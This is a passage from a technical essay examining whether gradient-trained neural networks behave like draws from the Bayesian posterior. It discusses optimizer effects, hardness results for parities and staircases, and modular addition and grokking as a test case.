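In 2020, Wenzel and co-authors sampled the posterior of finite networks directly, without using a Gaussian process, by running a Markov chain with minibatch gradients. Predictions from the posterior samples were worse than those from ordinary SGD. They improved when the posterior was cooled by raising it to the power 1/T, with T below 1. In a regression problem with a Gaussian prior, T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every example ten times and making the prior variance ten times smaller.

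A year later, Izmailov and co-authors used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the weights like a ball rolling over the energy surface. It is more accurate but needs far more computation. Without any cooling, their posterior averages outperformed both single trained networks and ensembles. They attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation. An image together with its shifted and mirrored copies provides more information than one example but less than several independent ones, so the correct likelihood is unclear. The predictions of trained ensembles differed from the posterior's, but were about as close to them as a standard Langevin sampler's.

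These two results are less damaging to premise 4 than they seem, because a theorem that holds for every κ and every prior variance also covers a cooled posterior in regression. But it would fail for a distribution with a different shape, which SGD's noise tends to produce.

Recent versions of the premise are weaker. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are easier to enter than others. They find that, for reasonable training settings, SGD's local steady state is effectively a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions are accessible. This result applies within the neighbourhood a run has reached and doesn't determine how often runs reach each one.

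By contrast, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training probably does not sample the posterior. For example, if the starting weights are standard Gaussian and the loss is a quadratic bowl, gradient descent for a time t shrinks the variance in a direction of curvature a to e^(−2at). For curvatures of 2 and 1 and t = 5, the resulting variances differ by a factor of 22,000, while the posterior variances differ only by about a factor of two.

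Scherlis and Belrose propose instead that the probability of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's total prior probability. To estimate that prior probability, they search outwards from a trained network in random directions until its behaviour changes. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from the initial distribution has about a one in 10^(360,000,000) chance of landing in the region around the trained network.

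Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with an extra penalty that made it generalize badly. Its region ended up smaller than that of an ordinary classifier, as the hypothesis predicts. However, this compares the sizes of the two regions, not how often training reaches them. Suppose one region has ten times the prior probability of another, but gradient descent reaches each from half of all starting points. The posterior then favours the larger region by 10 to 1, even though training reaches both equally often. They leave it to future work to measure the set of starting points that leads to a given result.

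### Large learning rates

The size of the steps can also take training to weights that the posterior almost never produces. Take a linear network with N hidden neurons, output weights u and input weights v, all starting from a standard Gaussian. Its single training example has input 1 and label 0, so the output f = u·v/√N is also the error. The NTK has a single value,

λ = (sum of all squared weights) / N,

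which starts close to 2. One step of gradient descent on ½f² gives exactly

f ← f × (1 − ηλ + η²f²/N),

λ ← λ − (ηf²/N) × (4 − ηλ).

If ηλ is below 2, the error shrinks and λ hardly changes. If η = 1.5, then ηλ = 3 and the error doubles at each step while its sign alternates. In the infinite-width limit, this doubling continues forever. At N = 10,000, starting from f = 1, the error reaches about 57 after seven steps. By then f²/N is no longer small, so λ falls sharply. λ settles near 0.15, and the error goes to zero.

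Lewkowycz and co-authors described this behaviour in 2020 and named it the catapult. If ηλ starts above 4, λ grows as well and training diverges.

For this task, λ stays close to 2 under the posterior, since fitting one example hardly constrains 20,000 weights. But with η = 1.5, training can settle only where λ is below 2/η = 1.33. The prior probability of this is about e^(−720) at N = 10,000, and it falls exponentially with N. Gradient descent reaches this region every time, without noise or crossing a barrier. The order of limits also matters, because the number of steps before λ changes grows like log N, so a theory that takes N to infinity at a fixed number of steps misses the change.

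In 2021, Cohen and co-authors trained many deep networks with full-batch gradient descent and measured the largest curvature of the loss. It typically rose during training until it reached about 2/η, the limit of stability for learning rate η, and then stayed there while the loss kept falling unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. A learning rate of 0.01 then leads to a largest curvature of around 200, and a learning rate of 0.02 to around 100. The posterior doesn't depend on η, so it can't match the curvature in both runs.

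### Adam and AdamW

Adam has infinite-width limits of its own. Yang and Littwin showed in 2023 that adaptive optimizers have a lazy limit and a feature-learning limit, as SGD does, but that the "kernel" in the lazy limit is nonlinear in the training errors. Sign descent on the output layer of a wide network shows what this means. If the remaining errors on the training examples are r₁, r₂ and so on, the output at x changes at a rate proportional to

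the average over neurons of φ(w·x) × sign( Σ rⱼ φ(w·xⱼ) ).

Gradient descent uses the same formula without the sign, so the average reduces to a sum of kernel values. The sign makes the update the same size for barely active and strongly active neurons, and doubling all the errors doesn't change the update.

For the ReLU network trained on one example with label 1, sign descent on the output layer predicts 0.5 on average at the input that agrees with the training input in half its coordinates, while the posterior mean there is 0.32. The discrepancy in the two-weight example can therefore persist at infinite width. The discrepancy vanishes if the activation is the identity, because the terms inside the average are then jointly Gaussian over the neurons, which makes the average with the sign proportional to the one without it. Sign descent then changes the function in the same direction as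 gradient descent but at a different speed, so its outputs are draws from the posterior even though its weights are not.

Weight decay causes a separate problem. In AdamW, each weight follows

θ ← θ − η × ( m/√v + λθ ),

where m and v are Adam's running averages of the slope and the squared slope, and λ now stands for the strength of the weight decay. At a balance point, m = −λ√v θ. A penalty of ½λ√v θ² on each weight would produce the same balance, so the matching Gaussian prior would have a variance proportional to 1/√v. This depends on the training data and changes during training, whereas the prior must be fixed before any data. A weight whose slopes are typically 0.01 has a penalty a hundred times weaker than one whose slopes are typically 1. Circuits for rare tasks tend to have small slopes, so AdamW should offset at least part of the stronger regularization that dilution causes under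 ordinary weight decay.

Adding a little weight decay to the two-weight example shows the effect. With ordinary weight decay, gradient descent from any starting point ends almost exactly at (0.4, 0.2), the most probable point of the posterior. Sign descent with AdamW's separate weight decay ends at (1/3, 1/3). Once it reaches the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, weight decay pulls both weights towards zero and the sign steps push both back up by equal amounts. These effects balance only if w₁ = w₂. Without noise, all runs of a given method end at the same point, so both methods also lose the spread of the posterior.

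Xie and Li proved in 2024 that if full-batch AdamW converges, its limit satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the training loss subject to every weight lying between −1/λ and 1/λ. The closest prior would therefore be uniform over that cube rather than Gaussian. That prior would still describe AdamW poorly, because in the two-weight example every solution inside the cube has the same posterior density, but AdamW always converges to the same one.

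This is compatible with Vaintrob's remark that researchers believe much of the mean-field analysis extends to Adam. Neurons trained with Adam can still respond independently to a shared background, but their final distribution won't follow the posterior's exponential formula.

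## Solutions the posterior favours but training does not reach in feasible time

The posterior gives every setting of the weights a probability, regardless of how long it would take to find that setting. An optimizer has only a limited number of steps, so some solutions may take too long to reach. Premise 4, that trained networks are distributed like posterior draws, can therefore fail even if the optimizer has no bias among the solutions it does reach.

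As κ goes to zero, the posterior concentrates on the weights that fit the training set best, so a fast way of sampling it would also find those weights. Finding them is NP-hard in general, so a fast method would also solve a large class of scheduling and routing problems that have no known fast solution. Langevin training eventually samples the posterior, but we should expect this to take exponentially long on some problems. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and the worst datasets might be very different from the ones people train on. Parities are more informative because the target is simple and the inputs are random.

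### Parities on a random subset

Suppose the target is the parity of a random subset of the d input coordinates. The argument that gradient training misses what the posterior finds has four steps:

1. A small network can compute the labels.
2. The mean-field posterior therefore learns them from polynomially many examples, by the width-robust theorem.
3. The gradient is almost the same for every subset.
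4. A little noise hides the remaining difference for any polynomial number of training steps.

The gradients are nearly identical because different parities are orthogonal. Under squared error, the labels enter each component of the gradient only through an average over inputs of y(x)g(x), where g depends on the current weights but not on the labels. Summing the square of this average over all 2^d parities gives the mean square of g, so for a typical parity the average is about 2^(−d/2) times the size of g. With d = 200, switching to a different subset changes a gradient component of ordinary size by about 10⁻³⁰. Orthogonality also limits fixed kernels, but here it applies at every step of training, so changing the hidden layers does not avoid the problem, and the gradient supplies almost no information about the subset until the weights already contain some.

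Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, turn this into a lower bound on the fraction of new inputs that the trained network misclassifies:

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/B + 2^(−d))^(1/4).

Here σ is the size of the noise added at each step and B is the number of examples in each batch. J is the total distance the gradient steps would cover if the labels were coin flips, and it doesn't depend on the subset. If the network's size, the number of steps, the range of the gradients and 1/σ are all polynomial in d, then so is J/σ. When d = 200 and the gradients are exact averages over all inputs (B infinite), reaching 60% accuracy requires J/σ to exceed 10¹⁴.

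The bound holds for any starting weights chosen before the subset. If the starting weights are random, it also holds for a single typical subset, because renumbering the input coordinates turns one subset into another of the same size without changing the distribution of the weights.

The data contain enough information to identify the right subset. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so 210 examples almost certainly leave only the right one when d = 200. If we write the labels as equations modulo 2, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, then finds it in a few million operations. The difficulty is specific to methods that learn from noisy averages, known as statistical-query methods. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that such methods can do little better than trying every subset, because a guess with fourteen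 of fifteen coordinates right has no more correlation with the labels than a guess with none right.

Suppose we run Langevin training on the error averaged over all inputs, at the polynomially small temperature that Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem allows. The two theorems together imply that training then takes more than polynomially many steps to reach the distribution it eventually samples. That distribution has low error, but each training step is a full gradient step plus noise, so the network stays near 50% accuracy for any polynomial number of steps.

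### What the parity result leaves open

The lower bound depends on independent Gaussian noise in the gradients. Without noise, a method with enough numerical precision could exploit the difference between the gradients for two subsets, which is about one part in 10³⁰ in the example above. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't resolve a difference that small, but its rounding errors are not independent Gaussian noise, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

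Batch size is a more serious limitation. With a million examples per batch, the last factor in the bound is 0.03, and J/σ only has to exceed 3 for the network to reach 60% accuracy. With one example per batch, the bound excludes nothing. A better proof would not fully remove this limitation, because Abbe and Sandon show that SGD with single examples can learn anything that any polynomial-time algorithm can learn from polynomially many examples, even with a little noise. They construct a network whose starting weights make SGD imitate the other algorithm step by step, including Gaussian elimination if the target is a parity.

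The construction shows that no proof of failure can cover every architecture, but nobody initializes networks this way, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary networks to succeed. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that when the starting weights are independent and random, both full-batch gradient descent and SGD fail on such targets, even without added noise.

The subset also has to be large. If it always contains k coordinates, the term 2^(−d) becomes 1/C(d, k), where C(d, k) is the number of such subsets. With k fixed, this is only polynomially small, and gradient descent can learn the parity in polynomial time. Label noise makes parities on even small subsets harder to learn. Gaussian elimination then fails, and according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, researchers believe that learning sparse parities is computationally hard at even very low noise levels. A posterior limited only by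 data could still concentrate on the right subset, so if that belief is correct, no practical algorithm can sample from it.

### Staircases and leap complexity

When a target depends on only a few coordinates, the time SGD needs varies with how the target is built up. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare a staircase,

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

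with its last term alone, x₁x₂x₃x₄. The learner doesn't know which four coordinates matter or in what order.

Suppose d = 100 and the input weights start at a typical size of 1/√d = 0.1. For the single product x₁x₂x₃x₄, the gradient for a neuron's weight on x₁ is proportional to the product of its weights on x₂, x₃ and x₄, which is about 0.001. The gradient from one random example fluctuates by order 1, so it takes about 1/0.001², or a million, examples for the average gradient to stand out from the noise. For a product of k coordinates, the same estimate gives d^(k−1) examples.

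The staircase needs far fewer examples. Its first term gives the weight on x₁ a gradient of order 1. Once that weight has grown, the small factor is gone, so the term x₁x₂ gives the weight on x₂ a gradient of order 1 too. The weights on the third and fourth coordinates then grow in the same way. Each stage takes about d steps, so the whole staircase takes hundreds of steps rather than a million, up to constant factors.

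For a learner limited only by data, the staircase is slightly harder. Identifying the product means picking one of 3.9 million subsets, which takes 22 bits of information, while identifying the staircase means picking one of 94 million orderings, which takes 26. Bayesian inference over these functions would need similar amounts of data for both, and the posterior does not reflect the thousandfold or greater difference in training time.

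The leap measures this difference. It is the largest number of new coordinates that any product in the target introduces, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ also has leap 4, because its terms introduce one, two and four new coordinates in turn.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a new example at each step needs about d^(leap−1) steps, and never fewer than about d. They trained a network with 300 neurons and d = 100 on the sum of the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The error fell in stages separated by plateaus, as the conjecture predicts. The network took roughly d steps to learn the first product, d³ for each of the next two and d⁴ for the last.

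The proof covers only two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with modified gradient steps, on certain functions of Gaussian inputs. The conjecture also excludes rare coincidences among the coefficients. A further conjecture is that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to about d^(leap/2), or 10,000 instead of a million for the single product.

The parity result may not generalize to real tasks that contain staircases, which are intermediate steps that can help SGD find a solution otherwise out of reach. For instance, adding x₁x₂ to the target x₁x₂x₃x₄ reduces the leap from 4 to 2 and the estimated number of training steps from d³ to d. To predict whether training finds what the posterior finds, we would need to know whether the task has such intermediate steps, which we cannot determine from the size of the smallest network that computes the target or the amount of data.

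### Samplers and Adam near the specialization transition

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) test practical algorithms on the teacher-student problem from their earlier work, a less extreme case than parities, with N equal to half of d. Once there is enough data, the posterior favours the specialized solution over the universal one, in which the student copies no individual teacher neuron. The theory predicts a different error for each solution, so a training run's error shows which one it has reached.

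An earlier check of the theory started the sampler near the teacher's weights, which are unknown in practice. The table shows where runs from random starting points stalled when the teacher had a single hidden layer.

| Algorithm | Teacher | P/d² | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ReLU, output weights with four values | 3 | Universal error |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | tanh, equal output weights | 2.5 | Universal error |
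| Adam | ReLU, equal output weights | 5 | Twice the universal error |
| Adam | tanh, equal output weights | 5 | Close to the universal error |

The Monte Carlo rows give half the error of a single sampled student, as an estimate of the error of an average over many students. Given the data, the teacher and a sampled student are distributed like two independent draws from the posterior, so their expected squared difference is twice the posterior variance. The average over all students has an expected squared error equal to the posterior variance, which is the minimum. An average of s students has (s + 1)/s times this minimum error.

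All four kinds of run quickly reached a plateau and eventually left it, but the number of steps needed to leave grew exponentially with d. When the hidden weights could only be ±1, Barbier and colleagues used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one. It found the specialized solution only when it started from the teacher's weights. They also adapted a polynomial-time message-passing algorithm, GAMP-RIE, whose error follows that of the universal solution at every amount of data. Their earlier paper left open whether any polynomial-time learner could do better on such targets, and they now conjecture that none can.

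For ReLU teachers, Adam stalls at exactly the error of one posterior sample confined to the universal solution. A test with a wider student supports this comparison. With d = 200, 160,000 examples and a teacher of 100 neurons, a student with 500 neurons reached 1.2 times the universal error, as predicted for an average of five such samples. Barbier and colleagues conclude that Adam behaves much like a Bayesian sampler. However, the posterior it appears to sample is restricted to a region that holds very little of the total probability once specialization dominates. Widening the student removes most of the excess error within that region, but Adam remains there.

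The tanh result fits this account less well. In that case, a single network trained with Adam performs almost as well as an average over many posterior samples, so it can't be a typical sample even from the restricted region. Barbier and colleagues attribute the difference to the tanh teacher having no quadratic part. Before specialization, the student can learn only a linear function, which an optimizer can fit as well as a Bayesian average does.

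In these experiments, the network's outputs remain out of equilibrium even under a sampler designed for the posterior, which qualifies the report by Ringel and colleagues that Langevin training brings outputs to equilibrium in practice. Barbier and colleagues argue that the regime is relevant to language models, since the most compute-efficient way to scale those also increases weights and training data in equal proportion. Their own networks are far simpler, though, and they extrapolate the exponential growth from simulations. The growth also depends on the teacher. When the teacher's output weights were drawn from a Gaussian instead of a few fixed values, they found no clear evidence of hardness, and they call the tests inconclusive. Perhaps the student can then align with the strongest neurons first, which makes the rest easier, but nobody has shown this.

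### Transitions in time and in sample size

SGD can change abruptly from one kind of solution to another as training continues, and the posterior can do the same as the number of examples grows. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compare these changes in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough to classify many of its solutions. The network compresses six features into two hidden neurons and reconstructs them. Only one feature is active in each input, with a strength between 0 and 1.

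Each feature has two weights, one for each hidden neuron, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. At many of the solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. When it is a hexagon, the network represents all six features. When it is a pentagon, the network represents five and always outputs 0 for the sixth. In a variant that Chen and colleagues write as 5⁺, the network instead outputs the sixth feature's average value, 1/12.

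For large P, the posterior weight of the region around a solution is approximately e^(−F), with

F = P × loss + λ log P + constant.

The loss here is the negative log-likelihood per example. The local learning coefficient λ measures how tightly the solution constrains the weights. In simple cases like these, it is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias), so its λ is larger by 1.5.

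| Solution | λ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.069 |
| 5⁺ | 8.5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.048 |

The posterior favours the pentagon, which has the smaller λ, until there are enough examples for the hexagon's lower loss to outweigh that difference. The formula predicts the switch at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior changed from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700.

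Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, more than enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. Some runs started near a square and others from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. The loss fell in steps, and its plateaus matched the known solutions. One sequence went from variants of the square to the pentagon and then to 5⁺. They saw no run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has the same λ as 5⁺ and a clearly lower error. They suggest that a barrier or a large distance between two solutions can prevent such a transition, or that it may occur but is unlikely at each step.

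SGD and the posterior therefore share a set of solutions here but may not move between them in the same way. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for those two. Even if the hypothesis is true, training may not make every switch that the posterior makes, and the sample size at which the posterior switches doesn't predict the step at which training would.

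### Following training at infinite width

Infinite-width theory can also describe gradient training directly, without using the posterior. Dynamical mean-field theory, the starting point of Bordelon and Pehlevan's fluctuation calculations, does this. Each neuron still responds to a shared background, but the background now changes during training. For each layer, the theory tracks how similar the activations for input x at time t are to those for input x′ at time t′, and does the same for the gradients passed back through the layer. To find these similarities, called kernels, one starts with a guess, simulates the histories of many independent neurons, averages them to get new kernels, and repeats until the kernels stop changing.

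With P examples and T training steps, each kernel in the theory is a table with PT rows and PT columns. Drawing random histories with this kernel as their covariance takes about (PT)³ operations by the standard method. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, the table has 10¹² entries and each round of the calculation takes about 10¹⁸ operations. Training a network of width N = 1,000 with full-batch gradient descent takes about N²PT = 10¹² operations per hidden layer, up to a constant factor. At this size, solving the theory takes about a million times as many operations as training the network.

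Researchers therefore look for cases where a few summary statistics can replace the full kernels. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) point to recent work by Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, who use subsampling and summary statistics to connect complicated learning dynamics to simpler effective descriptions.

Replacing the posterior with a theory of training doesn't remove the problem of long training times either. Abbe and colleagues note that the mean-field approximation to SGD breaks down beyond about d steps, which is long enough to learn a staircase function but not a product of four coordinates. Each initial weight has typical size 1/√d. If d goes to infinity along with N while the number of steps grows only like d, the initial weights on the four relevant coordinates shrink to zero, and so does the gradient that would make them grow. The limiting equations then predict a plateau that never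 ends, while SGD on a finite network leaves it after about d³ steps.

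## Modular addition as a test case

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have both a mean-field theory and detailed studies of networks trained by gradient descent, so we can check the four premises on a single example. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, starting again at 0 after p − 1. With p = 7, for example, adding 5 and 4 gives 2. The full addition table has p² entries. Usually a network trains on some of the entries and has to fill in the others.

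In 2022 Power and co-authors noticed that small transformers trained on part of a modular addition table often fit those entries quickly, fail on the other entries for a long time, and then suddenly get nearly all of them right. They called this grokking.

### Adding with waves

Place the seven numbers evenly around a circle, so that n sits at the angle 2πn/7. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles a and b, which a network can do with products:

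cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

For 5 and 4, the cosines are −0.22 and −0.90 and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The formula gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine for the number 2. The number 5 has the same cosine, but the corresponding sine formula gives 0.97, which matches 2 rather than 5.

The network can choose an answer for n + m by giving each candidate c the score cos(2πk(n + m − c)/p). The frequency k is the number of times the p numbers wind around the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its two neighbours each score 0.62. If we add the scores for k = 1, 2 and 3, the correct answer gets 3 and every other candidate gets −0.5.

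Neurons that add their inputs and then square the sum can produce these scores. Write θ for 2πk/p, and suppose a neuron computes

(cos(θn + α) + cos(θm + β))²

and passes the result to candidate c with weight cos(θc + α + β). If the phases α and β vary independently from neuron to neuron, the unwanted terms average to zero and leave ½ cos(θ(n + m − c)). If α = β in every neuron, the average is instead

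cos²(θ(n − m)/2) × cos(θ(n + m − c)).

The extra factor makes a frequency nearly useless for some pairs. When p = 7, k = 1 and the two numbers are 3 apart, the factor is 0.05, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

In 2023 Zhong and co-authors named two variants of the mechanism. In the "clock", the network multiplies the cosines and sines of the two inputs, and the scores depend only on n + m − c. In the "pizza", it adds the two points on the circle before applying a nonlinearity, and the scores also depend on n − m.

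### The mean-field posterior

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated the posterior for a network with one hidden layer, a z² activation and squared-error loss. They took the modular addition task and the network from Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023).

Under standard scaling, the infinitely wide network has a kernel that depends only on whether two pairs share their first number or their second. Shuffling the rows and columns of the addition table preserves these relations, so under the fixed kernel the true table is no more probable than a shuffled one. Rubin and colleagues conclude that learning the table with this kernel requires a number of examples proportional to p², essentially the whole table. So premise 1 fails for the fixed-kernel limit on this task.

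Under mean-field scaling, the neurons can adapt. Take one frequency, and let Φ be the squared strength of a neuron's wave at that frequency, assumed equal for the two inputs. The neuron's probability is proportional to exp(−p × s(Φ)), with

s(Φ) = Φ − cΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³ and c = 2σ²p²a² / (Nκ²).

Here σ²/N is the prior variance of an output weight, κ is the ridge, and a is the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned. The first term of s comes from the prior. The second favors neurons that respond to both inputs at the same frequency. The third is an extra penalty of strength γ that keeps the weights from growing without limit.

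For small c, the lowest minimum is at Φ = 0, and the neurons stay Gaussian. At c = 2√(γ/3), a second minimum, located at Φ = √(3/γ), becomes equally low. Below this value of c, the second minimum has a probability exponentially small in p, so it is an instanton in the sense used earlier, but here the mean-field equations include it. Premise 3 is not a problem as long as one expands around the correct limit.

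With p = 401 and N = 1,000, lowering κ to about 0.227 makes the two minima equally deep. Some neurons then acquire strong waves while others stay near zero, and a mixture of Gaussians replaces the single Gaussian. As more neurons change, the network learns more of the target, a falls, and c falls with it. This feedback keeps the minima almost equally deep until κ reaches about 0.175, when the second minimum dominates. The remaining error falls by about 30% between these two values of κ. Rubin and colleagues compare this transition to vapour condensing, where droplets and vapour coexist.

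Doubling the width N with everything else fixed halves c and moves the network back towards the Gaussian phase. If σ² and κ shrink like 1/N, as in mean-field scaling, c stays the same.

### What the calculation covers

For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues used the whole table as training data and lowered the ridge. In their approximation, the number of examples P and the ridge enter through P/κ, so lowering κ acts much like adding data. But with no entries held out, the calculation can't show a gap between training and test error. The results are numerical solutions of the equations, which the paper doesn't compare with sampled networks. The paper therefore doesn't fully support the claims in *Mean field sequence*, which describes this theory as a complete explanation of the modular addition network, verified to extremely high precision, and credits it with predicting the fraction of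 data at which the network switches.

The sampled networks were trained on a different target, the sum of a linear and a cubic function. Rubin and colleagues ran Langevin training on 200 networks at each of several sizes, with N = 700, d = 150 and 3,000 examples at the reference size. As they scaled everything up, the measured distribution of weights moved closer to the theoretical prediction, though differences remained near the transition. The networks began to learn the cubic part when κ fell to about 0.18. A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to do so. These results support premise 2 for networks of ordinary width under mean-field scaling, but on a task other than modular addition.

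There is a further complication for modular addition. The log-probability of a neuron is a sum of separate terms, one for each frequency, so the frequencies are independent within a neuron. By the end of the transition, nearly every neuron carries all 200 frequencies. Let s now be the fraction of neurons that have a strong wave at a given frequency. The kernel's eigenvalue for a product of two waves is roughly proportional to s if their frequencies match and to s² if they don't. The learned kernel therefore prefers the true table to shuffled ones by a factor of about 1/s, which is large when few neurons have changed and disappears when all of them have. This follows from the extra penalty, which acts on each frequency separately so that the equations can be solved. (With a more natural penalty on individual weights, an approximate analysis gave qualitatively similar phases.)

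### Networks trained by gradient descent

Also in 2023, Nanda and co-authors worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network places its inputs on circles and combines them with trigonometric identities, using only five of the 56 possible frequencies. The researchers divided training into memorization, circuit formation, and cleanup, as *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) recounts.

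*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a network closer to the one in the theory. It had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 23 with AdamW and cross-entropy. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together they covered all eleven. The phase of a neuron's output weights was twice that of its input weights, and the phases within each frequency group were spread evenly around the circle. Because the network used the same weights for both inputs, its neurons had α = β. In the version with squared activations, the extra factor gives the wrong answers 2n and 2m half the score of the correct answer, so He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator".

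They also prove, in a simplified setting, how a neuron gets its frequency. All frequencies grow at first, and the one with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest. Each neuron's frequency therefore depends on its initial weights, whereas the posterior doesn't depend on any initialization. Over many random initializations, training and the posterior could still produce similar populations of neurons, but nobody has shown that they do.

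Even the single-frequency pattern depends on the setting. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not learn a single frequency. An earlier theorem derives Fourier features from margin maximization (making the correct answer's score exceed every other score by as much as possible). It assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 88 for p = 23.

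### The delay

The posterior does not predict when during training a network generalizes. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) offers one explanation of the timing. A network that starts with large weights can memorize its training set quickly, but it generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk the weights to a suitable size. If weight decay acts alone, shrinking them by a factor r takes ln(r)/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001, shrinking the weights by a factor of eight takes about 2,000 steps if λ = 1 and about 20,000 if λ = 0.1. Starting with small weights removes most of the delay. *Omnigrok* also reports producing grokking on MNIST by starting with unusually large weights.

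This resembles a time-dependent version of mean-field scaling, but under mean-field scaling a tighter prior helps only if the ridge shrinks too. Dividing σ² by ten makes c ten times smaller, while dividing κ by ten as well makes it ten times larger.

The norm of the weights may not directly cause the delay either. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports an experiment that controlled this norm, and points instead to a fall in spectral entropy, which measures how evenly variation is spread across directions. Other work describes grokking as a shift from lazy to feature learning during training, which an equilibrium theory also leaves out.

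Rubin and colleagues did observe a delay under Langevin training, again on the cubic target. With 600 examples and N = 700, the test error dropped sharply late in training. At equilibrium, the same networks had the second minimum that the theory predicts, and this minimum became weaker as N increased to 2,800.

### Is there a phase transition in trained networks?

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for a transition in the final state of two-layer transformers trained with AdamW. They varied p and the fraction of the table used for training, with 50 random starts for each combination. For each network they measured how much of the variation in its hidden representations lay along the five strongest directions.

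The change became sharper as p grew, and the variation between runs kept increasing. In a smooth crossover, the change would have stayed gradual and the variation would have leveled off. A statistic comparing the runs also crossed at nearly the same training fraction for every p, about 0.39 in a broad sweep and 0.42 in a finer one. The type of transition is still unclear. One statistic suggested an abrupt, first-order change at the largest primes, but the runs near the boundary formed a single group, not the two expected from such a change.

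The single group is weaker evidence against the mean-field theory than it may seem, because changed and unchanged neurons coexist inside the same network in the theory's mixed phase, so different networks can all look alike. A histogram of neurons within each run would test this prediction more directly. The experiment also doesn't test convergence to infinite width, because the transformer's width stayed at 128 while p grew.

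### A ledger

| | Mean-field posterior | Networks trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | Waves with the same frequency for both inputs | The same |
| Frequencies in one neuron | Independent, eventually all of them | Usually one |
| Before the features appear | Gaussian neurons, little learned | Memorization of the training set |
| What brings the change | Lower ridge | Longer training, more data |
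| Loss | Squared error | Usually cross-entropy |
| Architecture | One hidden layer, activation z² | ReLU layers and transformers |
| Role of the initial weights | None at equilibrium | They select each neuron's frequency |

The features are the same in both columns, and in both a network without them fails to generalize. But the early phases differ more than the usual label "memorizing" suggests. At the ridge where the theory's transition begins, a is close to 1, which means the network has learned almost nothing, even about its training set. A Gaussian process needs a smaller ridge to memorize a table.

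A smaller difference is that one network uses the clock and the other the pizza. *Mean field sequence* acknowledges this difference between the theoretical and trained networks, and argues that one can modify either network to use the other variant. The algebra supports this for squared activations, because neurons in both cases add before they square, and giving the two inputs independent phases is enough to remove the dependence on n − m.

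### From one task to circuits in general

Vaintrob sees modular addition as an encouraging sign that infinitely wide networks contain the circuits that trained networks use. *Mean field sequence* argues that a mean-field analysis would have revealed the mechanism even if nobody had interpreted the trained network. Rubin and colleagues' work partly supports this, since they found the waves without inspecting any trained weights. But they relied heavily on knowing the task's symmetries, and we have no such description of most of what a language model does.

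Vaintrob also argues more generally that a simple task needs a certain number of examples regardless of width, so a network much wider than that number should behave as if it were infinitely wide. This doesn't explain the agreement on modular addition, where the transformer's width is much smaller than the number of examples needed. At p = 397, the boundary that Bi and colleagues found corresponds to more than 60,000 examples, for a transformer of width 128.

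The symmetry of the task explains more of it. Adding 1 to every first number gives the same task with shifted answers, and waves are the functions that such shifts change most simply. Rubin and colleagues show that the kernel's eigenvectors are waves at every width and ridge, even for the fixed kernel, which fails at the task. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, find the same structure in gradient training, where the leading terms are cyclic shifts, which the Fourier transform separates into nearly independent frequencies. Two very different learning methods lead to waves largely because of the task, so Fourier features are weak evidence that the methods find the same circuits in general. The methods differ in how many frequencies each neuron carries, which is a more demanding comparison.

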